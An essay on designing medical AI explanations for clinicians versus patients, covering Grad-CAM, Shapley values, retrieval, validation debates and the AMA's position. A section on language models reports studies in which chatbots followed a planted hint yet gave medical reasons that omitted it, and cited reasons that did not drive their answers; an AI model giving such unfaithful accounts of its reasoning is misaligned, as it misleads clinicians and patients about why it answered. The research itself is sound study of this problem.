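# Should explanations of medical AI be designed for clinicians or for patients?

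## What medical AI systems show, and who reads it

Medical AI systems are programs that learn from past cases to do clinical tasks, such as marking a shadow on a chest X-ray, estimating the risk that a patient will need intensive care, or naming a skin condition from a photograph. Their output is usually just a label, a score, or a box drawn on an image. Many of them use neural networks, which produce an output through millions of small calculations, and nobody can read a usable reason directly from them. Developers and hospitals therefore provide other material alongside the output. A *transparency tool* is anything that shows a person how a medical AI system works, how well it works, why it gave an output, or that somebody used it.

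The usual disagreement is over whether to design these tools for domain experts or for lay people. In medicine, the domain experts are clinicians, meaning health professionals who use an AI output in caring for someone. The right choice depends largely on what the reader is about to do with the output.

### One mole classifier, three users

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for a large experiment. It labels a photograph of a mole as either melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or harmless. The journal version of the paper came out in Nature Medicine in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. Given one melanoma and one harmless mole at random, the model would give the melanoma the higher score roughly 93% of the time, which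 is good but still leaves plenty of mistakes.

Three people might use such a classifier.

- (a) A dermatologist has looked at thousands of moles, can examine this one under magnification, and can cut it out for the laboratory if she doubts the label.
- (b) A primary care physician sees moles between sore throats and blood pressure checks. His decision is whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist.
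- (c) A person at home holds a phone over her own forearm. She decides whether to see a doctor at all.

The photograph and the label can be identical in all three cases. If the mole is wrongly labeled "harmless", the dermatologist has a fair chance of noticing the error, and the physician has some chance. The person at home may put the phone away, and then nobody else looks at the mole.

The home user belongs to a growing group. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools or chatbots for health information and advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The rise is much larger than the margin of error of three percentage points. Most of these people are presumably typing questions into a general chatbot, so the figure is only a loose guide to the audience for a mole classifier. In an earlier poll, reported in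 KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 42% of those who had asked a chatbot about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional. Some of them surely had no need to, but no professional went over the chatbot's answer, or any explanation it gave, with them.

### Explanations, model cards and notices

Transparency tools come in three kinds, and arguments about "transparency" often slide between them.

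An *explanation* gives reasons for one output about one patient. Xu and colleagues compared three kinds for their classifier. In the first, a heat map marked the parts of the photograph that most influenced the output. The second, similar-case retrieval, showed past images that resembled the new one. Every retrieved image had the label the classifier had just given, so a false "melanoma" would appear beside images that were all labelled melanoma. In the third, a separate language model wrote a short explanation. The study also tested a plain display with only the label and a confidence score. The score indicates how strongly the model favours a label but gives no reason for it, so it is not an explanation in the sense used here, although researchers often list it with the others. For systems that use laboratory values, the counterpart of the heat map is feature attribution, a list of how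 much each value raised or lowered the output.

Designers already tailor AI explanations to particular readers. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system for clinicians. Experts who knew the true diagnosis chose the relevant features of each training image from a fixed professional vocabulary and marked their locations, and the model learned to produce explanations in the same terms. *SketchXplain* (2026) turns the outline, colours and other warning signs of a lesion into a simple sketch to help non-specialists spot suspicious moles early. It draws on the "ABCDE" rule that doctors teach the public, whose first four letters stand for asymmetry, irregular border, multiple colours and a diameter larger than a pencil eraser.

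A *model card* is a standard summary of a system's purpose, data, tested performance and limits. It describes the system as a whole, so it is the same for every patient. A card for the mole classifier of Xu and colleagues might state that the classifier separates melanoma from ordinary moles in clinical photographs, and that its accuracy differed by 2.1 percentage points between lighter and darker skin. The card should add that the classifier has only two labels, so it will label a wart or a different skin cancer as either melanoma or an ordinary mole. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar distinction between explanation and transparency. It defines an explanation as information about the cause and reason for an output, and transparency as information about a system's internal workings and training data, which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

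Some of the information in a model card can also be shown on screen. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a test in which clinicians received information from the dermatologist-like system in stages. They first diagnosed 15 lesions on their own. They then diagnosed the same lesions with the system's label, its sensitivity (the share of melanomas it catches) and its specificity (the share of harmless moles it clears). In the last round, they also received the written and visual explanations. This design matters for later comparisons because knowing how often a system errs helps clinicians in a different way from knowing why it produced a particular output.

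A *notice* tells someone that AI played a part in their care. For the mole, it could be one sentence in the letter after the appointment, such as "Software assessed the photograph of your skin, and a doctor reviewed the result." A notice gives no reasons or error rates. Many people do not get even this. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. Asked whether their healthcare providers had ever used AI in their care, 46% were not sure, 37% said no and 16% said yes. Yet 81% thought a provider should tell them when AI helps to make a diagnosis, and 56% wanted to know even when it schedules an appointment.

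### From debugging to "interpretable to whom?"

*Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo, 2021) traces explanation methods to data science, where developers used them to find bugs and explore which variables mattered. Grad-CAM, the method behind many medical heat maps, also began as a tool for developers. A developer checking whether a network responds to the right pixels knows what a network is and can compare thousands of images, while someone reading the same heat map in a consulting room has one patient and a few minutes.

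By 2018 several researchers were arguing that whether a system is interpretable depends on the person and the task. Tomsett and colleagues developed this idea by defining six roles. *Creators* build or own the system. *Operators* give it inputs and receive its outputs, and *executors* make decisions informed by those outputs. *Decision-subjects* are the people those decisions affect. *Data-subjects* are the people whose records trained the model, and *examiners* audit or investigate it. One person can hold several roles, and the roles have different goals. An executor wants to decide well, while a decision-subject who is not the executor wants to know why the decision was made, perhaps to challenge it.

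Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar's *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* lists the questions that five groups would ask a model. Clinicians and patients both ask which characteristics led to the prediction and which other patients are similar. Clinicians also ask whether the model uses established medical concepts, while patients ask, "What can I change to alter the prediction?" That question makes sense for a heart-attack risk score but has no good answer for a mole, because the patient can't change the mole's border. Even a good list of patient questions therefore needs checking against the condition.

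Gerlings and colleagues spent six months following a Nordic start-up that was building LungX, a system that reads chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and helps hospitals plan intensive care. They found four groups with separate needs: the development team, the medical experts who labelled and checked the data, the clinicians who would make decisions, and the patients. After talking with clinicians, the company replaced its heat maps with boxes around the findings. Intensive care doctors wanted a number they could follow from day to day, and radiologists at one hospital were already scoring X-rays by hand to supply it, so the company automated a score. Its product owner also expected a radiologist to need much less help finding common abnormalities than a junior doctor in an emergency department. Clinicians are a varied group, which is why the mole example separates the dermatologist from the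 primary care physician.

The study is seriously limited because it rests on nine interviews with seven employees of the company, and no hospital had yet used LungX. Gerlings and colleagues conclude that people who work closer to the model need more accurate explanations, and that for patients the balance shifts towards explanations they can easily follow. That may well be right, but the study's only evidence about patients is what the start-up's employees assumed about them.

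Sorting people into groups can also mislead. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that grouping them by role alone conflates what they know with what they need, since an auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer without having the developer's training. Roles also shift, as when a dermatologist worried about a mole on her own back becomes a patient but keeps her expertise.

### The lay user and the patient

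"Lay people" covers two roles. A *lay user* is a person without medical training who operates the system and acts on its output. A *patient* is the person whose care the output affects, whether or not they ever see it. (Legal texts define "user" in their own ways.) In the terms of Tomsett and colleagues, a person using the system on a phone at home is operator, executor and decision-subject, while a dermatologist's patient may be only a decision-subject.

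| Setting | Who operates the classifier | Who acts on the output | Whose mole it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Dermatology clinic | The dermatologist | The dermatologist, with the patient's consent | The patient's |
| (b) Primary care | The physician or a nurse | The physician | The patient's |
| (c) At home | The lay user | The lay user | Usually the lay user's own, sometimes a child's or partner's |

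Whether to design explanations for experts or lay people is two questions. One arises when the lay person uses the system herself, because she and the clinician then both read an output and decide whether to believe it. The dispute in that case is about how much knowledge an explanation can assume, and who can still catch a wrong label after seeing the explanation. Researchers can test this by asking people to judge moles and counting their mistakes.

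If the lay person is a patient, they need different things from an explanation than the clinician, who has to get the diagnosis right. The patient may want to know that software was involved, why the doctor proposes a biopsy, and how to get a second look. A patient's practical ability to challenge a decision made with AI and have it reviewed is called *contestability*, and an experiment that scores lay people on their diagnoses barely measures it. A clinic can also explain the result to each reader separately, giving the dermatologist a heat map and sending the patient a letter. Even if an experiment found that written explanations mislead people who diagnose themselves, that would be a poor reason to withhold one from a patient whom a doctor has already examined.

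The line between the two positions is blurry. Tomsett and colleagues could not agree on who the executor is when a doctor consults a system about treatment. The doctor decides what to recommend and answers to the medical regulator for it, but the patient ultimately accepts or refuses. A patient who relies partly on the classifier's label to choose between a biopsy and three months of waiting is also acting on the output, though indirectly.

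### Appropriate reliance and automation bias

Whoever reads the output has to decide how far to rely on it. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. Xu and colleagues gave each lay participant twelve images, chosen so that the classifier was right on ten and wrong on two. A participant who copied every label would score 83.3% despite accepting both errors.

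The standard is demanding because nobody knows at the time which labels are wrong. Someone who can't tell would do best to follow the classifier every time, provided it is more accurate than she is. An explanation could help her spot the errors if the heat map or written reasons look right when the label is right and odd when it is wrong. If the explanation looks equally convincing in both cases, it can only make people more or less likely to follow every label, right or wrong.

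*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion more than its reliability warrants. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because nothing prompted them. A physician commits an error of commission if he refers a patient for surgery because of a false "melanoma" result, despite what he can see for himself. An error of omission can occur when software flags the suspicious photographs from a clinic's day and the doctor never opens the rest. If the software wrongly labels a single mole "harmless", the resulting missed cancer fits either description.

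The effect can be large. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a real danger, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no software at all, so having it had made them less watchful. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that clinicians reportedly stop looking for contrary evidence most readily when a machine reports a normal case, which makes "harmless" the worrying label for the mole classifier. Many primary care clinics also have the conditions under which, according to the same paper, people are least likely to catch an error: the system has usually been reliable, they are juggling several tasks, and their shift is nearly over.

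### Faithful and plausible reasons

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the output, and *plausible* if it sounds right to the reader. It can be one without the other. Suppose the training photographs of melanomas often included a ruler, because doctors measure the moles that worry them, and the classifier learned to use rulers as a sign of cancer. A faithful heat map would highlight the ruler, which would look absurd but be very useful because it would expose the fault. A paragraph attributing the diagnosis to irregular borders would hide the fault because it would look sensible.

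Xu and colleagues give a real example of a plausible reason for a wrong label. Their classifier labelled a dysplastic nevus, an odd-looking but benign mole, as melanoma. Starting from that label, the language model wrote an explanation that included the reason "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Such moles are often lopsided. The explanations in the experiment rarely contained made-up signs, but more often relied on criteria that were only partly present or hard to see in the picture. A dermatologist knows that many benign moles are a little asymmetrical and can weigh the reason accordingly. A person at home will see that the halves of the mole on her arm do not quite match and take this as confirmation.

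## How the explanation methods work, and whether they can be trusted

Most explanations are *post hoc*, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the classifier has finished. A wrong label can therefore come with a sensible-sounding reason. Heat maps, similar-case retrieval, feature attribution and written explanations usually work this way. They differ in how closely they follow the classifier's calculation and in how much a reader must already know to learn anything from them.

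### Heat maps

Grad-CAM is the usual explanation method for images. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies of systems that analyze photographs of the mouth. Only 47 of the studies described an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. In the last of these layers, each detector produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid with a high number wherever the detector's pattern turns up. Suppose the network has scored a photograph as melanoma. Grad-CAM then goes through these steps:

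1. Take the network's raw score for "melanoma".
2. For each cell of each feature map, work out how much that score would rise if the number in the cell rose slightly. This is the gradient.
3. Average the gradients across each feature map. The average is the map's weight, and it is negative if the pattern counts against melanoma.
4. Multiply every feature map by its weight, add the maps together, and replace any negative result with zero.
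5. Stretch the small grid to the size of the photograph and colour it in.

In symbols:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\qquad\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for label $c$, $A_{ij}^k$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight, and $L^c$ is the finished heat map. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

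Grad-CAM hides evidence against a diagnosis, as an invented example with two detectors shows. One detector responds to uneven dark pigment and has a weight of 0.8. The other responds to smooth, even colour and has a weight of −0.5. At the ragged edge of the mole, the two feature maps hold 2.0 and 0.4, so the heat map gets 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4. In the even centre they hold 0.2 and 1.8, which gives −0.74, and Grad-CAM replaces this with zero. The heat map therefore highlights the edge and leaves the centre blank, even though the centre was evidence against melanoma.

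The map is also less detailed than it looks. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 cells by 14, and smoothing those cells over the whole picture produces the soft glow on the screen. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that the map marks the regions that counted most without showing how the system interpreted them.

The reader has to judge whether the highlighted area supports the AI's label. A radiologist knows that fluid around the lungs tends to collect in their lower corners, so she can be suspicious of the label "fluid" if the highlighted area is near the collarbone. In a photo of a mole, the highlighted area will usually be somewhere on the mole whether the label is right or wrong, and a patient at home doesn't know which part of the mole should matter.

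### Similar-case retrieval

Before an image classifier picks a label, it turns the photograph into a long list of numbers. Retrieval software keeps these lists for a library of past images with known diagnoses. When a new photograph arrives, the software measures how far its list is from each stored list and displays the images whose lists are closest. It calculates distance as on a map, but with hundreds of coordinates, by squaring the difference on each coordinate, adding the squares and taking the square root.

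In image retrieval, two images are "similar" if the network treats them alike, which could be because both moles have a ragged border or because both photographs have the same lighting or contain a ruler. A dermatologist can tell when the resemblance is superficial, but someone at home sees several brown blotches that look like hers. Users need a trained eye to judge the retrieved images, so retrieval is less suitable for lay users than it seems, even though it requires no knowledge of statistics.

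The choice of which neighbours to show also matters. Suppose the ten images nearest to a borderline mole are six melanomas and four harmless moles (again, invented numbers). Showing all ten would let the reader see that the diagnosis is uncertain. The same-label display that Xu and colleagues used would hide the four harmless moles. A developer could fix this by showing the nearest cases whatever their diagnosis.

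### Feature attribution and Shapley values

For systems that use measurements instead of images, the most common explanations rest on *Shapley values*, which come from cooperative game theory. There, they divide joint winnings fairly among players who contributed different amounts. In a medical system, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's risk and a baseline risk. SHAP, the standard software method, estimates these values.

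Suppose a model uses heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, to predict whether a patient will need intensive care. With neither measurement, the model gives the baseline risk of 10%. For one patient, it gives 30% with lactate alone, 15% with heart rate alone, and 45% with both. The explanation has to divide the 35-point rise from 10% to 45% between the two measurements.

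How much lactate adds to the predicted risk depends on whether it is added before or after heart rate. If lactate is added first, it raises the risk from 10% to 30%, which is 20 points. If it is added after heart rate, it raises the risk from 15% to 45%, which is 30 points. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 25 points. Heart rate adds 5 points if it is added first and 15 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 10 points. Shapley values always add up to the total change in predicted risk, which here is the 35 points from 10% to 45%.

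With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order of arrival:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the risk the model predicts from only the inputs in $S$. The bracket is what input $i$ adds to that group, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. Twenty inputs make more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the answer from a sample.

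A screen that shows "lactate +25, heart rate +10" leaves out a lot, even though it looks complete. The table below adds a second invented model, B, to the one just described.

| What the model has | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measurement | 10% | 10% |
| Lactate only | 30% | 35% |
| Heart rate only | 15% | 20% |
| Both | 45% | 45% |
| Shapley value of lactate | 25 points | 25 points |
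| Shapley value of heart rate | 10 points | 10 points |

The two models produce identical explanations but work differently. In model B, each measurement adds the same amount to the risk whatever the other one is. In model A, the two measurements together add 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley calculation assigns half of that extra to each. Suppose the laboratory reports that it mixed up the lactate samples, and the clinician discards the result. The risk from model B drops by 25 points, which is the number shown on the screen for lactate in both models, but the risk from model A drops by 30.

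The baseline is also a choice. Most models can't run with a measurement missing, so the software fills the gap with values from a comparison group. A patient's lactate may look alarming compared with healthy adults but ordinary compared with other emergency department patients. A clinician therefore needs to know who is in the comparison group, as well as what lactate is and what a normal value would be.

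The 25 points describe the model, not the patient's body. The calculation doesn't show that high lactate is making this patient worse, or that lowering it would reduce the risk by 25 points. High lactate may simply be a sign of the underlying illness. Similarly, a drug that slows the heart would improve the second input, heart rate, but might harm the patient.

CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post by a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes how easily a clinician can read a cause into an explanation. Suppose a system flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the explanation lists low blood pressure as the top factor. This shows only that the model used blood pressure. It is not evidence that sepsis made the blood pressure drop, as a clinician might conclude, although it may have. The problem is worse for patients, because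 they ask what they can change. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2025) concludes that these methods are good at describing how a model works but poorly suited to giving patients advice they can act on.

### Written explanations

A written explanation is the easiest of the four to read but has the loosest connection to the classifier. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, to justify their classifier's labels. GPT-4V received the photograph and the label but no information about the classifier's calculation, so it could describe the mole accurately and still be wrong about why the classifier chose that label. It could presumably also have justified the opposite label for the same photograph.

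Xu and colleagues add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident, and that they used its first answer each time without selecting or refining answers. Asking for the evidence on both sides, for example, might have produced text that gave less support to wrong labels.

A written explanation needs the least knowledge to understand, because anyone who reads the language can follow it. Checking it perhaps takes more knowledge than checking any other kind, because the reader must know what an irregular border looks like, how often harmless moles have one, and which signs are missing from the explanation.

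Many chatbots answer medical questions and give reasons for their answers. Because the same model produces both, the reasons could in principle describe what led to the answer. Researchers have begun to test whether they do.

### Do heat maps show what the network used?

Researchers can test a heat map method by replacing the network's learned settings with random numbers. A heat map that depends on what the network learned should then change completely, but some methods produce nearly the same map as before. A more laborious test is to remove the pixels that the heat map ranks highest, retrain the network, and measure how much its accuracy falls. Several methods did little better on this test than a random ranking of pixels. Researchers have also changed images in ways that people can't see and got different heat maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which reviews this work,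 warns that the tests have problems too. For instance, if a tester covers the important pixels with a plain grey patch, the network may fail because it wasn't trained on images with grey patches, and the result then depends partly on the patch's colour.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), published in Nature Machine Intelligence in October 2022, is the best-known medical test of heat maps. It compared seven heat map methods on chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the reference, and a separate group marked the same images as a human benchmark. The researchers then measured how often the hottest point of each heat map fell inside the reference outline, counting only X-rays on which the network had found the condition.

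Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% below that of the radiologists. For lung lesions, which are often small, the gap was 65.9%. When scored on how much the areas overlapped, it was only about a quarter worse on average and beat the radiologists on two findings. Oddly, the network was excellent at telling which X-rays contained a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker (a score of 0.969, where 1 is perfect), but the hottest point landed on the device only 35.7% of the time.

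This study doesn't quite show that heat maps are unfaithful, though people often cite it as proof. If the hottest point misses the device, the heat map may be misrepresenting what the network used. But the network may also have relied on something else in the image, in which case the heat map is faithful and the network is at fault. A map that correctly showed a network relying on the ruler in a melanoma photograph would count as a miss. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. Their result does rule out using the maps to locate disease, and Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes the team as calling the maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

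Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested something nearer to what a clinician wants, namely whether a heat map can reveal that one particular output is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. There were plenty of errors to detect, since between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms. For every flag, the researchers calculated how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest:

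$$E=\frac{\text{share of the heat map's total that falls on the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}$$

A value of 1 means the glow is spread evenly over the whole image, including the blank corners. If misplaced glows reveal errors, false alarms should have lower values than correct flags.

At the home hospital, in pairs of one correct flag and one false alarm from the convolutional network, the correct flag had the higher heat map value 48.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. The network's confidence was higher for the correct flag 64.6% of the time. In Hanoi the heat map did better, at 61.8%, but confidence again did better still, at 68.5%.

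This improvement in Hanoi was misleading because, among flags of similar confidence, a more concentrated heat map went with slightly more errors in the home data but fewer in Hanoi. A warning system that combined confidence with heat maps and was tuned on the home data therefore got worse when used in Hanoi. Adding the heat map to confidence did not improve this system by more than about one percentage point anywhere. Two other methods, SHAP and LIME (which repeatedly hides parts of an image and records how the output changes), showed the same shift between hospitals.

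Both networks passed the check with random settings, so their heat maps did depend on what they had learned. The link is even tighter for the convolutional network. Before Grad-CAM discards the negative numbers, the cells of the map add up to a fixed multiple of the network's score, apart from a constant, so the map is the score spread over the picture. If the network confidently labels something in the lung a tumour because it resembles one, the map highlights that area. The map correctly shows the network's evidence, but the reader still can't see that the label is wrong.

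The study had no human readers, and a radiologist looks for more than whether the highlighted area falls on the chest, so it doesn't prove that heat maps are useless to her. Grad-CAM did much worse on the second network, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. On a set of Stanford findings, the hottest point fell in the right place 38.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the convolutional network and 88.8% for radiologists. The mole classifier of Xu and colleagues is also a vision transformer, so the heat maps in that experiment may have been poor too, though results for lungs may not carry over to moles.

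### Do a language model's reasons match what drove its answer?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model answered and listed clinical concepts as reasons for its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again, counting a concept as a real reason if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the listed concepts met this test, and the figure was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Two models that agreed on an answer usually cited quite different concepts.

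*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. For each step of its reasoning, the model had to quote the words in the question that it relied on, and the researchers blanked out those words. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

The test behind these percentages is stricter than it looks, because it counts a reason as real only if removing it changes the answer. For example, a doctor might diagnose a heart attack from crushing chest pain, a typical heart tracing and a blood test that shows damage to the heart muscle. If she would still make the diagnosis without any one of these, the test would count none of her three reasons as real. Good diagnoses often rest on several findings that each support the same conclusion, which may be why correct answers scored lower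 than incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues also found the lowest scores on the easiest questions, which fits this interpretation.

The test can also err in the other direction, because a model that gives unstable answers may change its answer for no reason. In a worked example about a newborn, Bolla and colleagues count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a real reason because deleting it changed the answer. But the syndrome is the model's own diagnosis and doesn't appear in the case as they print it, so it is hard to tell what the deletion removed.

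A second experiment by Afolabi and colleagues avoids these difficulties because the researchers introduced the cause themselves. They added a hint to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT picked that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Since only the hint had changed, it must have caused most of the new answers. Yet the explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it, while Claude's mentioned it about half the time. The researchers searched for mentions by keyword and may have missed subtle ones, and companies have since replaced all three models. Still, a reader of those explanations would have seen medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint. A referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis may have the same effect, although this experiment used only explicit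 hints.

Some reports of high faithfulness measure whether an explanation matches the source text, not whether it reflects what determined the answer. In *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026), reviewers judged between 91% and 96% of ChatGPT's explanations to be faithful to the text it had read. An explanation can pass that check by citing a symptom that is in the notes but had no influence on the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues in the models' defense that their explanations help predict how they will behave. That could well be true despite the hint results, because an explanation may carry some information about a model's general habits and still omit what decided a particular case.

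### The argument for validation instead

Several researchers conclude that nobody should get explanations of single cases, whether expert or lay. The best-known statement is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. Babic and colleagues made a related case in Science the same year, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. The argument goes roughly like this:

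1. A post hoc explanation is a reconstruction, and for any single patient it may differ from what the system actually did.
2. The reader can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, and tends to read an unclear one as a sign that the system is right.
3. So an explanation can't assure anyone that the output for this patient is correct, and it may give false comfort.
4. Testing on many patients can show how often a system is right and whether it helps. Developers, hospitals and regulators should rely on that.

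The evidence for the first step is good for written explanations and mixed for heat maps, where some methods pass basic checks and others fail. But the argument doesn't really depend on it, because the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues suggests that even a heat map with an exact mathematical link to the score can fail to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

The second step has some support even among experts. When three dermatologists graded the explanations in the mole study, their agreement was 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If specialists differ this much about which explanations are good, a lay reader is unlikely to be able to tell. Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten lay people rate chatbot replies to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the three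 models, while the lay people rated them all about equally well. This is weak evidence, because the groups were very small and judged different qualities.

Developers sometimes offer clinicians' ratings as evidence that their explanations work. In *PulmoX-Net*, a study of a chest X-ray system, reviewers gave 100 heat maps an average plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5, but all 100 came from images that the system had classified correctly. Heat maps for misclassified images might have been rated just as highly, in which case a heat map's plausibility would not help clinicians detect the system's mistakes.

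Experiments on clinicians' decisions can test how strongly the second step holds in practice. A dermatologist who sees a ruler highlighted on a heat map has plainly learned something, so the claim has to be that such lucky cases are too rare to make up for the misleading ones.

The philosopher Alex John London supports the last step by comparing AI systems to drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They were right to, because experience and trials showed that it worked, while many treatments based on elegant theories turned out to be useless or harmful. London argues that if medicine can accept drugs because they are shown to work, it can accept accurate AI systems without requiring explanations of their outputs.

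### Three replies

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that developers should build models people can read, such as short scoring systems, instead of trying to explain opaque models afterward. A hypothetical scoring system for intensive care might give two points for high lactate and one for a fast heart rate, with staff calling the specialist team at three points. The calculation itself is a complete and faithful explanation of the score.

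Such models may be less accurate. Ankolekar warns that demands for transparency can push developers towards simpler models that diagnose less well. Rudin denies that simpler models are usually less accurate when the inputs are a table of meaningful measurements, as they are for the intensive care score. Avoiding a loss of accuracy is harder with photographs and X-rays, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Even a perfectly readable score doesn't establish causes. The two points for lactate accurately describe how the model works, but they are no reason to think that lowering lactate will help. A patient also can't judge whether two points was the right number.

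Another reply is that explanations are valuable as long as developers read them. The post from CHAI shows two brain scans that a model correctly classified as containing a tumour. The explanation method highlighted the tumour in one scan and the eyeball in the other. A doctor who received only the correct label would not have suspected anything, but a developer who sees the eyeball highlighted knows that the model has learned a shortcut and may fail on other scans. CHAI notes that this flaw is common in brain imaging, and that developers now often remove eyes and skulls from the images before training.

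Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use. One misleading explanation among thousands matters little to a developer, who can test a suspicion by covering the eyeball and running the model again. Selvaraju and colleagues named detecting biased training data as one use of Grad-CAM, and also reported that their maps helped untrained people identify the stronger of two networks. That is also a judgment about a whole system, so lay people might help compare products, but it doesn't give them a way to check whether a model has classified their own mole correctly.

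The most serious reply, made in *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), is that a model validated on one set of patients can do badly at a different hospital, so people need to know which features drive its predictions. London's analogy is weak here because an aspirin tablet is the same chemical in every hospital, whereas a classifier's accuracy depends on the local X-ray machine, how staff position the patient, and which patients come in.

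Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network caught 42.4% of cases of edema, or fluid in the lungs, at the hospital where they trained it, and only 0.8% at Stanford. The network still ranked Stanford's patients quite well, giving higher scores to those with edema than to those without. But the cut-off score for raising the alarm, which the researchers had set at the first hospital, was far too high for Stanford, so a hospital there that relied on the original validation would have missed nearly every case.

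Explanations probably would not have prevented the failure. The heat maps at Stanford did differ from those at the first hospital for most findings, so a developer monitoring them in bulk might have noticed that something had changed. But the developer could not have told from that change whether the network had become less reliable, let alone that the alarm threshold was wrong. That requires a sample of local X-rays on which radiologists have already agreed the diagnosis. With such a sample, the hospital can simply reset the threshold, and Chapagai and colleagues advise using it for that and for checking the confidence scores. Their result is a strong objection to validating a system only once, at another site, but it does little to support giving each clinician or patient a heat map to compensate.

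## The case for designing for clinicians

A dermatologist can shrug off a bad explanation of a mole because she already knows what melanomas look like. That is the main reason for writing explanations for clinicians. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The clinician makes the decision and answers for it.
2. An explanation protects only a reader who can check it against knowledge that did not come from the system.
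3. The patient is best served through a clinician who understands the output and translates it.
4. An explanation simplified for everyone loses the detail that the check needs.

If all four hold, developers should write for clinicians and leave it to clinicians to tell patients what they need to know.

The American Medical Association (AMA), a national organisation of US doctors, takes a position close to this. In June 2025 its delegates voted that explainable AI should be the norm in clinical care. The AMA's news service sets out the terms in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025). An AI device counts as explainable only if a "qualified human" can interpret its explanation and act on it. An independent party, such as a regulator or specialty society, must judge whether the device meets that test, because the AMA does not accept the developer's word. The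 AMA also wants unexplained tools to be rare, and it wants evidence of safety and efficacy for every tool, whether or not the tool explains its output.

According to a 2025 AMA press release, the council that prepared the policy reasoned that without an explanation, clinicians cannot apply their training to the decision. They may feel compelled to act on information without knowing its source or whether it is accurate.

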